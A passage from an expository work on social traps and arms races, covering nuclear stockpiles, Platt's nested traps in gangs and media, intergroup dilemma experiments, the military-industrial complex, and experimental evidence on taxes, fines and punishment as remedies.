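| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,770 | 5,042 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 34 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 280 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 120 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 | 12 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| **Total** | **9,614** | **9,745** | **4,012** | **12,187** |

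The total number of nuclear warheads fell by 54 in a year because Russia and the United States were dismantling old ones, but usable stockpiles rose by about 130. Russia accounts for 91 of the extra warheads, largely because Kristensen and Korda revised their estimate of its shorter-range weapons, so most of the rise does not come from building new warheads. China added about 20, and India and North Korea about 10 each. The figures for China's and India's deployed warheads are especially uncertain.

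The arguments for expansion sometimes show that these countries are reacting to one another, which one year's totals cannot show. SIPRI reports that American supporters of nuclear weapons want to put more warheads on existing missiles and reactivate empty launchers in response to China's deployments. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country and could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States by about 2030. Even with 1,000 warheads, however, China would have only about a quarter as many as either country, and France and Britain have lived with a much greater disparity for decades.

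The growing number of connected rivalries makes a balance harder to reach. India is increasingly developing missiles that can reach all of China, while still planning for a conflict with Pakistan. Smith points out that in Richardson's model, each pair among three countries may be stable while the three together are not. Suppose each country adds 0.15 units of arms for every unit a rival has, and fatigue removes 0.2 for every unit of its own. Between any two of them, arms levels would stabilize. With three, each country adds 0.3 units for every unit its two rivals each have. This is more than fatigue removes, so all three keep arming.

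## How traps come to hold one another in place

When three countries arm against one another, the rivalries are all at the same level, and each adds to the others. Traps can also lie inside other traps, at levels such as person, organisation and state, with each trap rewarding the behaviour that sustains the others. Platt called these *nested traps* and gave a street gang as one example. He thought they were much harder to solve than simple traps.

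### What keeps a gang going

A boy slashes some tyres, and the rest of his gang admire him for it. Next time he does something more daring, and so do they. This is already an invisible chain, and it would continue even if the gang had no contact with anyone else.

But the gang also gets something from its surroundings. Rival gangs offer fights to win, and the police offer the excitement of a chase. Adults in the neighbourhood often protect the members and applaud their daring, which Platt thought expressed the adults' own suppressed resentment of the larger society. As the gang gains experience, it meets professional criminals, who support it and in turn make their living by supplying what the larger society wants.

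Behaviour that does harm at one level therefore earns a reward at another. A fight may injure a boy and draw the police to his gang, but it also wins him friends and frightens the gang's rivals. If a judge locks up the most daring member, the gang still has rivals and needs to replace him, and a younger boy sees a chance to be admired. If the leaders of two gangs agree to a truce, their members still admire daring, so sooner or later somebody breaks it.

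Platt saw a similar nest of traps in violent news and entertainment. Newspapers and broadcasters compete for audiences, and violence attracts them. Reports of hijackings prompt imitations, which supply more news, while audiences come to believe that nothing else is important. His evidence for the competition was that hundreds of leading newspapers and magazines had closed in 20 years. The closures show that it was hard to survive, but not that the surviving publications printed more violence to stay in business.

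He concluded that there might be no cure for media violence unless some authority changed all three loops at once. For gangs, he thought any general change would require interrupting every loop, which might take an ideological revolution or a total change in the city's structure.

### How cooperation can make a conflict worse

Suppose two gangs of three compete for a street. Each member either fights or stays home, and staying home is worth 5 to him. If the gangs send equal numbers, the street is worth 9 to every member of both gangs. Each additional fighter raises that value by 3 for everyone in his own gang and lowers it by 3 for everyone in the other, whether or not they fought.

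A boy who fights gives up 5 and gains only 3, so he loses 2. But his gang as a whole gains 9 from the 5 he gives up, so all three members are better off if they all fight than if none does. The table shows what each member gets when everyone in a gang makes the same choice.

| | The rivals stay at home | The rivals fight |
|---|---|---|
| **His gang stays at home** | 14 | 5 |
| **His gang fights** | 18 | 9 |

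The two gangs are in a prisoner's dilemma. If a gang fights, each of its members gets 4 more whatever the rivals do, but if both gangs fight, everyone gets 9 instead of 14. The members of each gang also face a dilemma among themselves, because each would rather stay at home while his friends fight. If all six stayed at home, there would be peace.

The gangs prevent shirking by admiring those who fight. If admiration is worth 3, a boy who fights now gains 1 instead of losing 2, so all six fight. Each ends with 12, including the admiration, but would have had 14 if none had fought. By preventing shirking among its own members, each gang has made the conflict between the gangs worse.

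Suppose a youth worker persuades one gang to stop admiring fighters. Its members stay at home and get 5 each, while the rivals take most of the street. The reform is unlikely to last, because the members would each get 12 if they went back to their old ways. A truce fails because each boy, who gets 14 when everyone stays at home, could still gain 1 by slipping out to fight and being admired for it.

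### Whether all the loops have to change

In this example, either of two changes is enough to bring peace. If both gangs stop admiring fighters, nobody fights, even though the street is as valuable as before. Nobody fights either if the street stops being worth fighting over, because the admiration a fighter gains is worth 3 and he gives up 5.

The result changes if the rewards are larger. Suppose a fighter gains 6 from his own share of the extra territory and 6 from admiration. If either reward is removed, the other still exceeds the 5 he loses by fighting, so he goes on fighting. Ending the behaviour requires changing every loop only if each one alone is enough to sustain it, or if the remaining loops soon restore one that is removed. Platt gave no evidence that either was true of gangs.

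He also described an opposite case, from Roland Tharp and Ralph Wetzel's 1969 book on changing behaviour in everyday settings. They worked with delinquent children who got attention from being scolded, excitement from the police and admiration from friends. For each child, they looked for a teacher or adult friend who saw him every day and could reward him at once for reading or paying attention, for example with marks he could exchange for television or horse riding. Within a few weeks, as his behaviour began to change, his teachers, parents and the police changed their attitudes to him, and his friends began to admire him for different things. Tharp and Wetzel could then withdraw.

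They had added one new reward, and the rest of the network adjusted to it. This may work for one child because everybody around him responds to him. But a rival gang does not put down its weapons just because one member of the other gang has started to read. Platt's summary also leaves out how many children relapsed and how many would have improved anyway.

In 1996, through Operation Ceasefire, the Boston police and their partners told gangs that if any member killed somebody, they would pursue the whole gang for every offence they could find. This gave members a reason to restrain one another, though the rivalries and the neighbourhoods stayed much the same. Anthony Braga and colleagues (2001) found that the programme was associated with a 63 per cent fall in the monthly number of youth homicides. Researchers dispute how much of this fall the programme caused, because killings were falling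 in many American cities at the time. The programme also offered social services and involved local clergy, so the threat may not explain all of its effect. Still, the results suggest that changing the rewards inside gangs can reduce their worst violence without an ideological revolution, even if the gangs survive.

The same distinction applies to alcohol, another of Platt's examples. He described a drinker whose physical need, family and friends, local bar, the liquor industry, and a culture that does much of its business over drinks all keep him drinking. He thought society could reduce alcoholism but not eliminate it, which may be right. Still, people do stop drinking while the bars stay open, so an outer loop can keep producing new cases without preventing everyone already caught from leaving.

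### Does a rival make people cooperate?

Apart from the admiration, the game with the two gangs has the same payoffs as an experiment that Gary Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef published in 1994. Psychologists call this game the *intergroup prisoner's dilemma*. In their seminar slides, *Experimentvorstellung*, Dengler and Mahl describe how 90 male students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem played either this game or one of two ordinary prisoner's dilemmas without a rival group. Each player had 5 Israeli shekels to keep or contribute, and nobody could talk.

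A player's incentive to keep the money was the same with or without a rival group, so people who considered only their own payoffs should have behaved the same way in both cases. Instead, players facing a rival group contributed almost twice as often. The average number of contributions was 5.47 with a rival, against 2.37 and 3.07 in the two games without one. Dengler and Mahl suggest two possible reasons: players identified with their group, and they wanted to do better than the other group. Either motive would encourage contributions, as admiration does in the example, although these players were strangers and did not have to be taught to admire a fighter.

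Bornstein and Erev (1994), in *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance*, report that competition between groups also raised cooperation within them in a real-life setting where people could vary their effort. They attribute at least part of the increase to motivation rather than to any change in the payoff structure.

Rivalry between groups can increase cooperation within them, but the effect can wear off. In *Experimental study of repeated team-games*, Bornstein, Winter and Goren had people play for 40 rounds. Those with a rival group cooperated more at first than those without one, but they gradually contributed less until the difference disappeared. They seem to have learned that contributing cost them money. A rivalry may therefore get people to make sacrifices for a while, but they need some other reward to keep making them.

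Conversation inside a group can make traps hold one another in place. In *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, Goren and Bornstein divided 120 students into 20 sessions, each with two teams of three playing 60 rounds. In half the sessions, team-mates could talk to one another before each round, but never to the other team. Players contributed 25 per cent of the time in the silent sessions and 63 per cent when team-mates could talk.

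The ten sessions with talking ended very differently, so their average gives weaker support than it seems to for the idea that cooperation inside groups feeds the conflict between them. Three sessions ended in nearly total conflict. In four, both teams agreed to stop contributing, and the peace lasted. The other three ended somewhere in between. The sessions without talking also drifted towards peace, though some players went on contributing to the end.

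The peaceful teams usually retaliated if even one rival contributed. Their members contributed 86 per cent of the time after a round in which at least one rival had contributed, and 4 per cent of the time after a round in which none had. Offers of peace worked when a team went from three contributors to none in a single round. A team that cut back from three to two got no response, because its rivals could not tell whether it was offering peace or one member had let the others down. If its members were no longer cooperating, the team was worth attacking.

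A group that can control its members can fight harder, but it can also make a credible offer of peace and keep to it. In the gang example, the boys admire only fighting. If they also admired a friend for staying home during a truce, the same loyalty would help the truce last. Weakening a group from inside may reduce the number of fighters, but it may also remove the only people who could negotiate an end to the fighting.

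### Helping one's own side without hurting the other

In these games, a player cannot help his own group without harming the other, so someone who contributes might want to hurt the rivals or might only want to help his own side. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, separated these motives by adding a second pool. Contributions to either pool helped the player's own group at a cost to him, but only one pool also harmed the other group. People mostly used the harmless pool.

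Groups formed in a laboratory have no history of hatred, so Weisel and Böhm, in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, ran the same game with football fans and supporters of political parties. These people were also reluctant to actively harm the other side. Weisel and Böhm then offered people a choice between helping only their own group and helping the other group as well. Greater hostility between groups now had an effect, because people could express it by refusing to help the other group.

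People also differ in how they respond when helping their own group harms outsiders. In three experiments, Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018), in *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups*, let players keep a unit of money, invest it in their own group or invest it for everybody. A unit was worth 1 euro to a player who kept it, 50 cents to each group member if invested in the group, and 25 cents to each person in both groups if invested for everybody. Players favoured their own group over the whole. In a second version, investing in one's own group also took 25 cents from each outsider. Players whom a separate test had classed as concerned for others then invested less in their group, while the more self-interested kept investing in theirs whether or not it hurt outsiders.

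These results weaken the idea that conflict between groups needs hatred to continue. They also suggest a remedy, finding ways for people to serve their own group without threatening another. States can do this only with weapons that do not threaten a neighbour, such as forts.

Even harmless loyalty to a smaller group uses money or effort that could have gone to the larger one. In *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani measured this over 20 rounds in 171 online groups of six, each split into two subgroups of three. In every round, each player had one coin to keep or invest. If at least four of the six invested in the whole group, all six received 2 coins. In some groups, players could instead invest in their own subgroup, and all three members received 2 coins if at least two of them did so.

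| | Whole group only | Local option added | Local option and larger payoff for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested in the whole group | 68.1% | 44.7% | 60.7% |
| Invested in own three | – | 26.9% | 12.1% |
| Kept the coin | 31.9% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Average earnings | 34.6 coins | 32.4 coins | 41.6 coins |

The local option gave people another way to earn money, yet they earned slightly less with it than without it. It hardly changed how many people kept their coins, but those willing to cooperate split their investment between the local groups and the whole group, and the whole group met its target less often. Raising the whole group's payoff from 2 coins to 2.5 restored most of the investment in it, but this drew coins away from the local groups, and the number of people who invested did not rise significantly.

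Pilgrim and colleagues also found that members identified more strongly with a group after it met its targets, and that players who identified more with a group at the start were more likely to invest in it. This could create a small loop in which success and loyalty sustain each other, whether in a local group or in the whole.

How people think of themselves affects how much they give, even when the payoffs stay the same. Wit and Kerr (2002), in *"Me versus just us versus us all" categorization and cooperation*, prompted players to see themselves as six individuals, as two subgroups or as one collective. Players gave more at whichever level the prompt emphasised, and they gave least to the collective when they thought of themselves as two subgroups. They could give more to the collective while keeping some sense of their subgroups. They also gave more to it when members were presented as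 distinct individuals, or when they had something in common with members of the other subgroup.

### The military-industrial complex

In his farewell address in January 1961, President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, warned Americans about the influence of what he called the military-industrial complex. Platt described it as a large-scale invisible chain. Companies earn money from weapons, the armed services get new equipment and larger commands, and members of Congress get jobs for their voters, so each has a reason to support the others' requests. A rival's weapons make those requests easier to justify.

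Some weapons programmes fit this description well. In 1989 the US defence secretary, Dick Cheney, tried to cancel the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Congress kept paying for it, and members from Texas and Pennsylvania, where the manufacturers had plants, led the campaign to save it. The jobs are independent evidence that keeping the programme brought a reward. But the Marine Corps also wanted the aircraft, so local jobs were not the only reason it survived.

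The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere shows how people at one level can limit a remedy at another. To win military support, President Kennedy promised an active programme of underground testing. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States carried out more nuclear tests after it than before. The weapons laboratories kept their work, and the arms race continued.

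It is harder to show that such interests determined how much the country spent. American military spending fell from about 6 per cent of national income in 1986 to about 3 per cent in 1999, and it also fell after adjusting for inflation. Contractors had strong reasons to resist the cuts, but many had to merge or leave the business. Spending had also dropped after the wars in Korea and Vietnam. It has followed wars and threats more closely than the interests of arms companies, which wanted contracts throughout.

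The Soviet Union's arms buildup is hard to explain by private profit, because the country had no shareholders or private contractors. Its ministries and weapons designers had budgets and careers to protect, so a broader version of the argument could include them. But a broader version is harder to test, since every country with an army has officials who benefit from having one.

Costanza observed that American defence spending changed little from one party's administration to the next, but either a permanent arms lobby or a permanent Soviet threat would explain this. Overall, the evidence suggests that the military-industrial complex had more influence over which weapons the country bought, and how long it kept buying them, than over total spending. It could still make restraint harder by ensuring that any cut had organised opponents at home.

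### How to show that traps are nested

Showing how social problems affect one another is much harder than drawing links between them. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues (2023) attempted it for the whole planet in *Evolution of the Polycrisis*. They borrowed the idea of an *evolutionary trap* from biology, where it means a once-useful response that becomes harmful when the surroundings change. They identified 14 such traps for humanity, including short-termism, overconsumption, dependence on existing infrastructure, and division between societies, and judged that 12 could already be in an advanced phase, with a high risk of lock-in.

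The researchers also judged 45 per cent of the pairwise interactions between traps to be reinforcing, and only 3 per cent to be dampening. If they are right, progress on one trap will often help with others, and neglecting one will often make others worse. But these figures are judgements, not measured effects. Showing that traps are nested in Platt's sense also requires evidence that one rewards the behaviour behind another. Two problems can grow together without such rewards because both have the same cause, such as economic growth.

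*Intergroup Conflict* (Bornstein, 2002), a review of experiments on rival groups, distinguishes what is rational for an individual, for his group and for everybody. An investigator studying a supposed nest of traps would need to measure the payoffs at each level separately, because one cannot stand in for another. In a gang conflict, these payoffs might be a boy's standing among his friends, the gang's territory and the neighbourhood's injuries.

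The investigator would then need to see what happens when somebody removes one reward at a time. Suppose a city could compare four similar districts, and found these numbers of gang fights a month:

| | Rivalry continues | Rivalry ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Members still admire fighters** | 20 | 17 |
| **Members stop admiring fighters** | 18 | 3 |

Ending the rivalry alone prevents 3 fights, and ending the admiration alone prevents 2. If the two causes were unrelated, ending both should prevent about 5 and leave 15, but only 3 remain. Each reward had kept the fights going when the other was gone, as Platt's claim about changing all the loops requires. If ending either one alone had left 3 fights, the two would have depended on each other, and the city could have changed whichever was easier.

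Counting fights only once could miss a reward that returns later. In the gang that the youth worker reformed, fights would fall at first and then return as its members began losing the street. The investigator would need to keep counting fights and occasionally ask the boys whom they admired. If admiration for fighters recovered before the fighting did, and only where the rival gang was still active, that would be good evidence that the rivalry had restored the admiration.

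Nobody can assign countries, or the researchers, companies and governments that compete over AI, to such conditions. Historical events sometimes remove one reward and leave another, although they usually change other things as well. The end of the Soviet Union removed America's main rival but left American arms companies in place, and US military spending fell substantially. India and Pakistan are closer to the opposite case. For decades both bought most of their major weapons abroad, so neither had a domestic arms industry on the American scale to lobby for more weapons, yet they continued to arm against each other. Their armed forces still had budgets and influence to defend, so the rivalry was not the only source of reward for arming.

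## What experiments show about changing the rewards

In a laboratory, researchers can change one reward and leave the others alone, which seldom happens elsewhere. Since the 1980s, psychologists and economists have tested taxes, fines and agreements on small groups placed in artificial traps. Most of the remedies they tried appear in two lists from the Michigan group. Platt said there were five ways out of a trap but described six. Cross and Guyer's book listed four, which Costanza summarised.

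| Platt (1973) | Nearest match in Cross and Guyer (1980) |
|---|---|
| Bring the long-run consequence forward | Change the rewards so that the trap becomes a trade-off |
| Add an immediate reward or penalty | The same |
| Reward a competing behaviour | The same |
| Change the long-run consequence itself | None |
| Get outside help to break a locked-in loop | Protect the victims, for example by social insurance |
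| Set up a superordinate authority | Rely on a superordinate authority |
| Not on his list, though he thought education useful | Teach people to see traps and avoid them |

Platt used the toll road as an example of bringing a consequence forward. Highways in Indiana and Ohio were jammed until the legislatures set up corporations that sold bonds to build new ones. Builders got wages and investors got a return long before most drivers benefited from the road. Penicillin, by contrast, changed a long-run consequence by making syphilis curable. Insurance softens the harm but does neither of these things. It gives nobody a reason to avoid the trap, and it may even weaken the reasons people already have.

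Taxes and fines are forms of *counter-reinforcement*, a reward or penalty added so that the immediate consequence of an act encourages the same behavior as its long-run or collective consequence. Cross and Guyer thought this was the most promising approach to any trap.

### A tax that turns a trap into a trade-off

On the ten herders' pasture, any charge over 8 would deter a herder from adding an ordinary cow. A charge of exactly 18, which is what the cow costs the nine neighbours, also makes the owner bear all the damage his cow does. If a herder has an unusually good cow that would earn him 25 instead of 10, he can add it, lose 2 in grass, pay the 18 and still be 5 better off, while the charge covers what his neighbours lose. A charge of only 9 would also admit a cow worth 12, although it costs the village 20. With the right charge, the herders face what Cross and Guyer called a trade-off,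 in which each can consider only his own interest without harming the village.

Costanza applied the idea to the dollar auction at the point where Ben has bid 95 cents and Ann a dollar. If the auctioneer now charges $2 for a bid of $1.05, Ben will lose a dollar even if he wins, but only 95 cents if he quits. Costanza calculated that a tax of about 86 per cent is enough, since it raises the price of the bid to $1.95.

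But the tax works only because it comes as a surprise. Costanza's calculation applies it only to the new bid. If the auctioneer had charged 86 per cent from the start, Ben would already owe $1.77 for his 95-cent bid, whether he went on or not. Raising would cost him another 19 cents, which is still a good bet if he thinks Ann has a one-in-five chance of stopping. To deter a bidder who is sure of winning, a permanent tax would have to make each 10-cent raise cost a dollar, a rate of 900 per cent.

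Costanza tried the tax in his classes and found it very effective at stopping the bidding at any level, especially if the revenue was used to even out the two bidders' losses. He did not report how many auctions he ran or how they compared with untaxed ones, so this is more a demonstration than a test. His students may also have taken a sudden tax as a hint from their teacher to stop.

Experiments with shared resources provide better evidence. *Taxation observability and cooperation in a social dilemma with heterogeneous populations* compares two taxes on what players took from a common resource, with the revenue returned to the group in both cases. One tax charged every unit at the rate of the harm it did to others, while the other charged only for units above the socially best level. Both taxes reduced extraction, raised efficiency and made incomes within groups more equal, but the tax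 on every unit reduced extraction further. Letting players see one another's decisions had an effect only when there was no tax, when it made free-riding easier.

How the revenue from a tax is used also matters. In *Carbon Pricing, Carbon Dividends and Cooperation*, groups had to keep harmful consumption below a threshold to avoid simulated climate change. A carbon tax with equal dividends reduced consumption. Unequal dividends reduced it further and also lowered the share of groups that failed, from 22 per cent in the baseline condition to 6 per cent.

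### Who would tax the superpowers

Costanza then proposed a tax on nuclear weapons. In his account, weapons are a trap because a government pays to build them, while the much larger cost of using them falls later and on everyone. A tax equal to the difference would make governments pay it when they build the weapons, without restricting what they could build.

Setting the tax rate would be hard, partly because nobody knows whether the chance of a warhead being used is closer to one in a thousand or one in a million. If the warhead would do $100 billion in damage, the first estimate implies a tax of $100 million and the second a tax of $100,000. Governments that think their weapons prevent wars would also want a credit for the damage avoided.

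The more obvious obstacle is finding someone to collect the tax. In the auction, the auctioneer can impose a tax, but he could just as easily end the game. Nobody has that authority over two nuclear powers, and Costanza thought the weapons themselves made it unlikely that anybody would. He therefore asked whether the audience could impose the tax. A peace movement makes weapons a greater political liability, but often for only one side, which may then decide that the prize is worth even more. He preferred a cartel of non-nuclear countries that would refuse to trade with the nuclear powers, especially in natural resources, unless they paid the tax. The revenue could go to poor countries.

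A boycott would, however, leave the non-nuclear countries with a collective-bad dilemma of their own, because each would lose trade by taking part and would do best if the others carried it out while it went on selling. Costanza compared the cartel with labour unions, which did change employers' behaviour without any authority above both sides. But a union can picket a factory and shame a neighbour who crosses the line, whereas a copper exporter has much less to fear from the other members of a cartel. Costanza called his proposals preliminary.

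### Deals, signals and lessons

Competitors without a tax collector can still change the payoffs by paying one another. Platt, for example, advised bidders in the dollar auction to let one of them take the dollar and share the profit. *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* reports laboratory experiments in which one player offered another money to avoid a costly conflict. When acceptance was binding, the payments reduced the number of conflicts, as theory predicts. But responders turned down 30 per cent of binding offers, even though proposers offered a more equal split than predicted. Perhaps some people would rather fight than accept terms they think unfair. Some people also avoid conflict by using non-binding offers, although in theory these are useless because the person who takes the money can still fight.

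Groups can also reach peace without any payment. Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden (2014), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, studied players who could either produce wealth or try to take it from others. When the same people met repeatedly, some groups stopped fighting, often after a good deal of conflict at the start. To get there, players first had to make themselves vulnerable, and winners had to refrain from taking what the defeated owned. Such signals are convincing because they involve a sacrifice, but they are dangerous for anyone who has misjudged the other side. Many groups never stopped fighting.

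Education, the last item in Cross and Guyer's list, has a mixed record even in the dollar auction, where bidders can protect themselves by staying out. Players learn from losing and from seeing what others lost. Hafenbrädl and Woike found that the lesson carried over from a different game with the same structure, but not from an ordinary competitive auction in which the loser pays nothing. Apparently, people have to learn about escalation itself, which practice at competing does not teach. Hafenbrädl and Woike also describe an attempt by Graf and colleagues (2012) to train people not to choose to beat a competitor at their own expense. In the control group, 31 per cent made that choice. The most effective of five kinds of training reduced the figure to 23 per cent, a difference that could well be due to chance.

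Practice also helped in *An experimental investigation of overdissipation in the all pay auction*, where every bidder paid whether or not he won. People bid less with repetition but still too much in total, and their bids matched the theory only when they both repeated the auction and participated actively. Two governments in a crisis have few chances to practice in this way.

### Who pays for the punishment

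Members of a group can also fine one another. Suppose that a herder can spend 3 to make a neighbour who has added a cow lose 9. The fine exceeds the 8 that the neighbour gains from the cow, so the threat of it stops him from adding one. The nine other herders save 2 each, or 18 in total, when one of them spends 3. But the herder who spends the 3 saves only 2, so he ends up 1 worse off than if he had let the cow graze, and 3 worse off than if somebody else had paid.

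Punishing a defector benefits the whole group but leaves the punisher worse off, so each member would rather leave it to someone else. This is the *second-order dilemma*. A village that relies on mutual punishment to escape a collective-bad dilemma needs someone to act as Platt's missing hero. If the villagers are narrowly self-interested, nobody will, so the threat of punishment isn't credible.

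The second dilemma may still be easier to solve than the first. A herder who keeps his cow at home gives up 8, while one who pays for the fine gives up only 1, which a little anger or public spirit can outweigh. Penalties also have an advantage over rewards because nobody has to carry out a threat that everybody believes, whereas a village that rewards restraint must pay every restrained herder every year.

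The Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi tested this in 1986 with 48 groups of four. Each player could give some of his money to the others, who received double the amount, and in some groups he could also pay into a fund that fined whoever had given least. A purely selfish player would have paid nothing into the fund, but enough people paid to raise giving, particularly when their money bought large fines. Players who had scored low on a test of trust gave less when no fund existed, but they were especially willing to pay for one. This makes sense if they held back for fear of being exploited, since the fund protected them from that.

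### Talk and fines

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, doubted that herders needed an outside ruler. She published *Covenants With and Without a Sword* with James Walker and Roy Gardner in 1992. The title is a response to Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words.

Groups of eight students divided tokens between a safe investment and a common pool whose return fell as they put more into it. With 25 tokens each, they could easily ruin the pool. In some groups, players could pay a fee to impose a larger fine on another player. In others, they could talk, either once or before every round, but nothing enforced their agreements. The table shows what share of the pool's maximum possible yield the groups earned, before and after subtracting fees and fines.

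| What players could do | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenters' rules | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, and choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

When players could fine each other but not talk, they used the shared pool better, but the cost of the fines left them worse off than players who could do neither. Some players fined others at random or in revenge. Talk alone did much better, contrary to Hobbes's view that agreements need force behind them. The groups that did best had discussed a joint plan and chosen their own system of fines, which they rarely needed to use.

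The last row needs some caution because only a few groups could choose whether to use fines, and those that chose them may have been better at agreeing from the start. Groups that declined fines got 56 per cent, about the same as groups that could only talk. But the gap between 9 and 67 per cent after costs does not depend on any group's choice. The power to fine was wasteful when players could not talk, but useful once they had agreed what counted as an offence.

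### Why people punish at all

In most of these groups, a player might have punished defectors so that they would treat him better in later rounds. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tried to remove this motive in a 2000 experiment. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens a round. Each token contributed to a common project returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group gained 0.6. After seeing what the others had contributed, players could spend money to reduce one another's income.

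Players who stayed in the same group contributed 7.5 tokens on average without punishment and 17.0 with it. When the experimenters shuffled players into new groups each round, punishment raised the average from 3.7 to 11.5. Punishment therefore raised contributions in both cases, but part of its effect in the stable groups came through continuing relationships, which an average across both kinds of group would hide.

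In a second experiment, published in *Nature* in 2002, none of the 240 students met the same person twice, so a punisher could not benefit if a defector later contributed more. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from the other player. Over six rounds, 84 per cent of the students punished at least once, and about three-quarters of all punishments went from above-average contributors to below-average ones. In the last of these rounds, more than three-quarters of players contributed at least 15 of their 20 tokens, whereas about the same proportion had contributed 5 or fewer in the last round without punishment. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment largely to anger, which participants said they would feel towards someone who contributed much less than they did.

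Anger thus solves the second-order dilemma for some people, but each token they spend on punishment destroys four in total, one of the punisher's and three of the victim's. In short games, these losses can cancel the group's whole gain from better cooperation. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds in 2008. Groups with punishment earned more than groups without it in the long games, but not in the short ones. In the long games, the threat of punishment had become credible, so groups rarely had to use it. People who judge a new system of penalties by its first results may therefore reject it too soon.

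### Moving to the group that punishes

People who benefit from penalties may still not choose them. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this in 2006 by letting 84 students choose between two communities before each of 30 rounds. Both communities had a common project like Fehr and Gächter's, but members could reward or punish one another in only one of them.

At first only about a third of players chose the community with sanctions. Some of them contributed a lot and punished those who had not, which lowered their own early earnings. Meanwhile, contributions in the other community fell towards nothing. By the end, more than nine in ten players had joined the community with sanctions and were contributing nearly everything they had. Many who had been free-riding a round earlier started contributing as soon as they arrived, and some started punishing too. As free-riders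 became scarce, punishing them cost almost nothing, so the second-order dilemma also shrank.

This is encouraging for voluntary agreements, but the result depends on each community having its own project, so that those who stayed outside the one with sanctions got nothing from it. On a shared pasture, a herder who refuses to join the village agreement still grazes the grass that its members save, so he has good reason to stay out, as Schelling's four outsiders did. The experiment is therefore better evidence for agreements whose benefits can be limited to members, such as a trading bloc with lower tariffs, than for agreements about the atmosphere or an arms race.

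### When penalties backfire

A weak penalty can produce less cooperation than no penalty. In experiments published in 1999, Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick asked people to play managers in a polluting industry that had agreed to limit its emissions. People who faced a small fine and a low chance of inspection broke the agreement more often than people who faced no penalty. They were also more likely to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one, and when they weighed the costs and benefits, they found cheating profitable. Strong penalties raised cooperation again, since people who are weighing costs and benefits will respond to a large enough cost.

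In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found something similar outside the laboratory. They counted how many parents came late to collect their children from ten day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six of the centres charged 10 shekels, about $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Lateness at these centres rose to about twice its earlier level, and it stayed there when they dropped the fine after 12 weeks. There was no such change at the four centres that never charged a fine.

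Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered the possibility that, guilt aside, parents had not known what the centre would do if they were persistently late, and inferred from the small fine that it would do nothing worse. Either would explain why removing the fine did not restore punctuality.

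Whether the fine failed depends on its purpose. A pollution tax can succeed while some firms go on polluting and paying, but a fine for breaking a limit fails if firms keep breaking the limit and paying. A charge that fully paid teachers for their time would have turned lateness into a trade-off, and some extra lateness might then have harmed nobody. The ten-shekel fine did not fully pay teachers for their time, and it did not deter anybody.

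Players can also punish people who cooperate. In a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a version of the common-project game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities. In Boston, Melbourne and Copenhagen, players punished mainly those who had contributed less than they had. In Athens, Muscat and several other cities, many also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18.0 of 20 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens.

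The researchers called this *antisocial punishment*. Some of it was probably revenge. A player who had lost money for free-riding could not tell who had punished him, but he could guess it was a generous contributor. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where surveys found weaker disapproval of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. These correlations come from only 16 groups of participants, mostly students, so they cannot establish the cause, but they show that the same rules can produce opposite results among people with different expectations. They also fit Ostrom's finding that fines worked badly until players had agreed what they were for.

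### From a few tokens to firms and states

Gintis (2000), in *Beyond Homo Economicus*, values laboratory work because experimenters control the rules, the information and the payoffs. This control lets them separate causes that occur together outside the laboratory. The experiments are therefore good evidence that many people will pay to punish defectors and that agreement makes fines more useful, but they do not reliably show how large either effect would be in an industry or between governments.

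Small stakes are perhaps the least serious difficulty with these experiments. Martin Kocher, Peter Martinsson and Martine Visser raised the stakes in a common-project game in South Africa and reported in 2008 that neither contributions nor punishment changed significantly. But even the higher stakes were sums a person could afford to lose, whereas a company facing bankruptcy or a state that fears invasion has much more at risk.

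Detection is a greater problem. In most of these games, players see exactly what everyone contributed, so they can punish every defector. If breaching a safety rule earns a company $10 million and inspectors catch one breach in 20, the fine must exceed $200 million before the company expects to lose money by cheating. Platt had a similar difficulty in mind when he wrote that punitive laws do little in many areas, but made an exception for traffic offences, where detection is likely and payment quick.

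Firms and states also consist of many people, so those who make a decision may not be the ones who pay for it. A student who defects pays his own fine, but a company's shareholders may pay for a decision that earned its manager a bonus. Anger makes students punish others at their own expense. It may have less influence on a ministry that has to justify the cost of a trade sanction to its exporters, or more if voters are furious and somebody else bears the cost. Groups also tend to compete harder than individuals. Tim Wildschut and colleagues (2003) reviewed many comparisons and found that groups playing one another in games such as the prisoner's dilemma cooperated less on average than single players.

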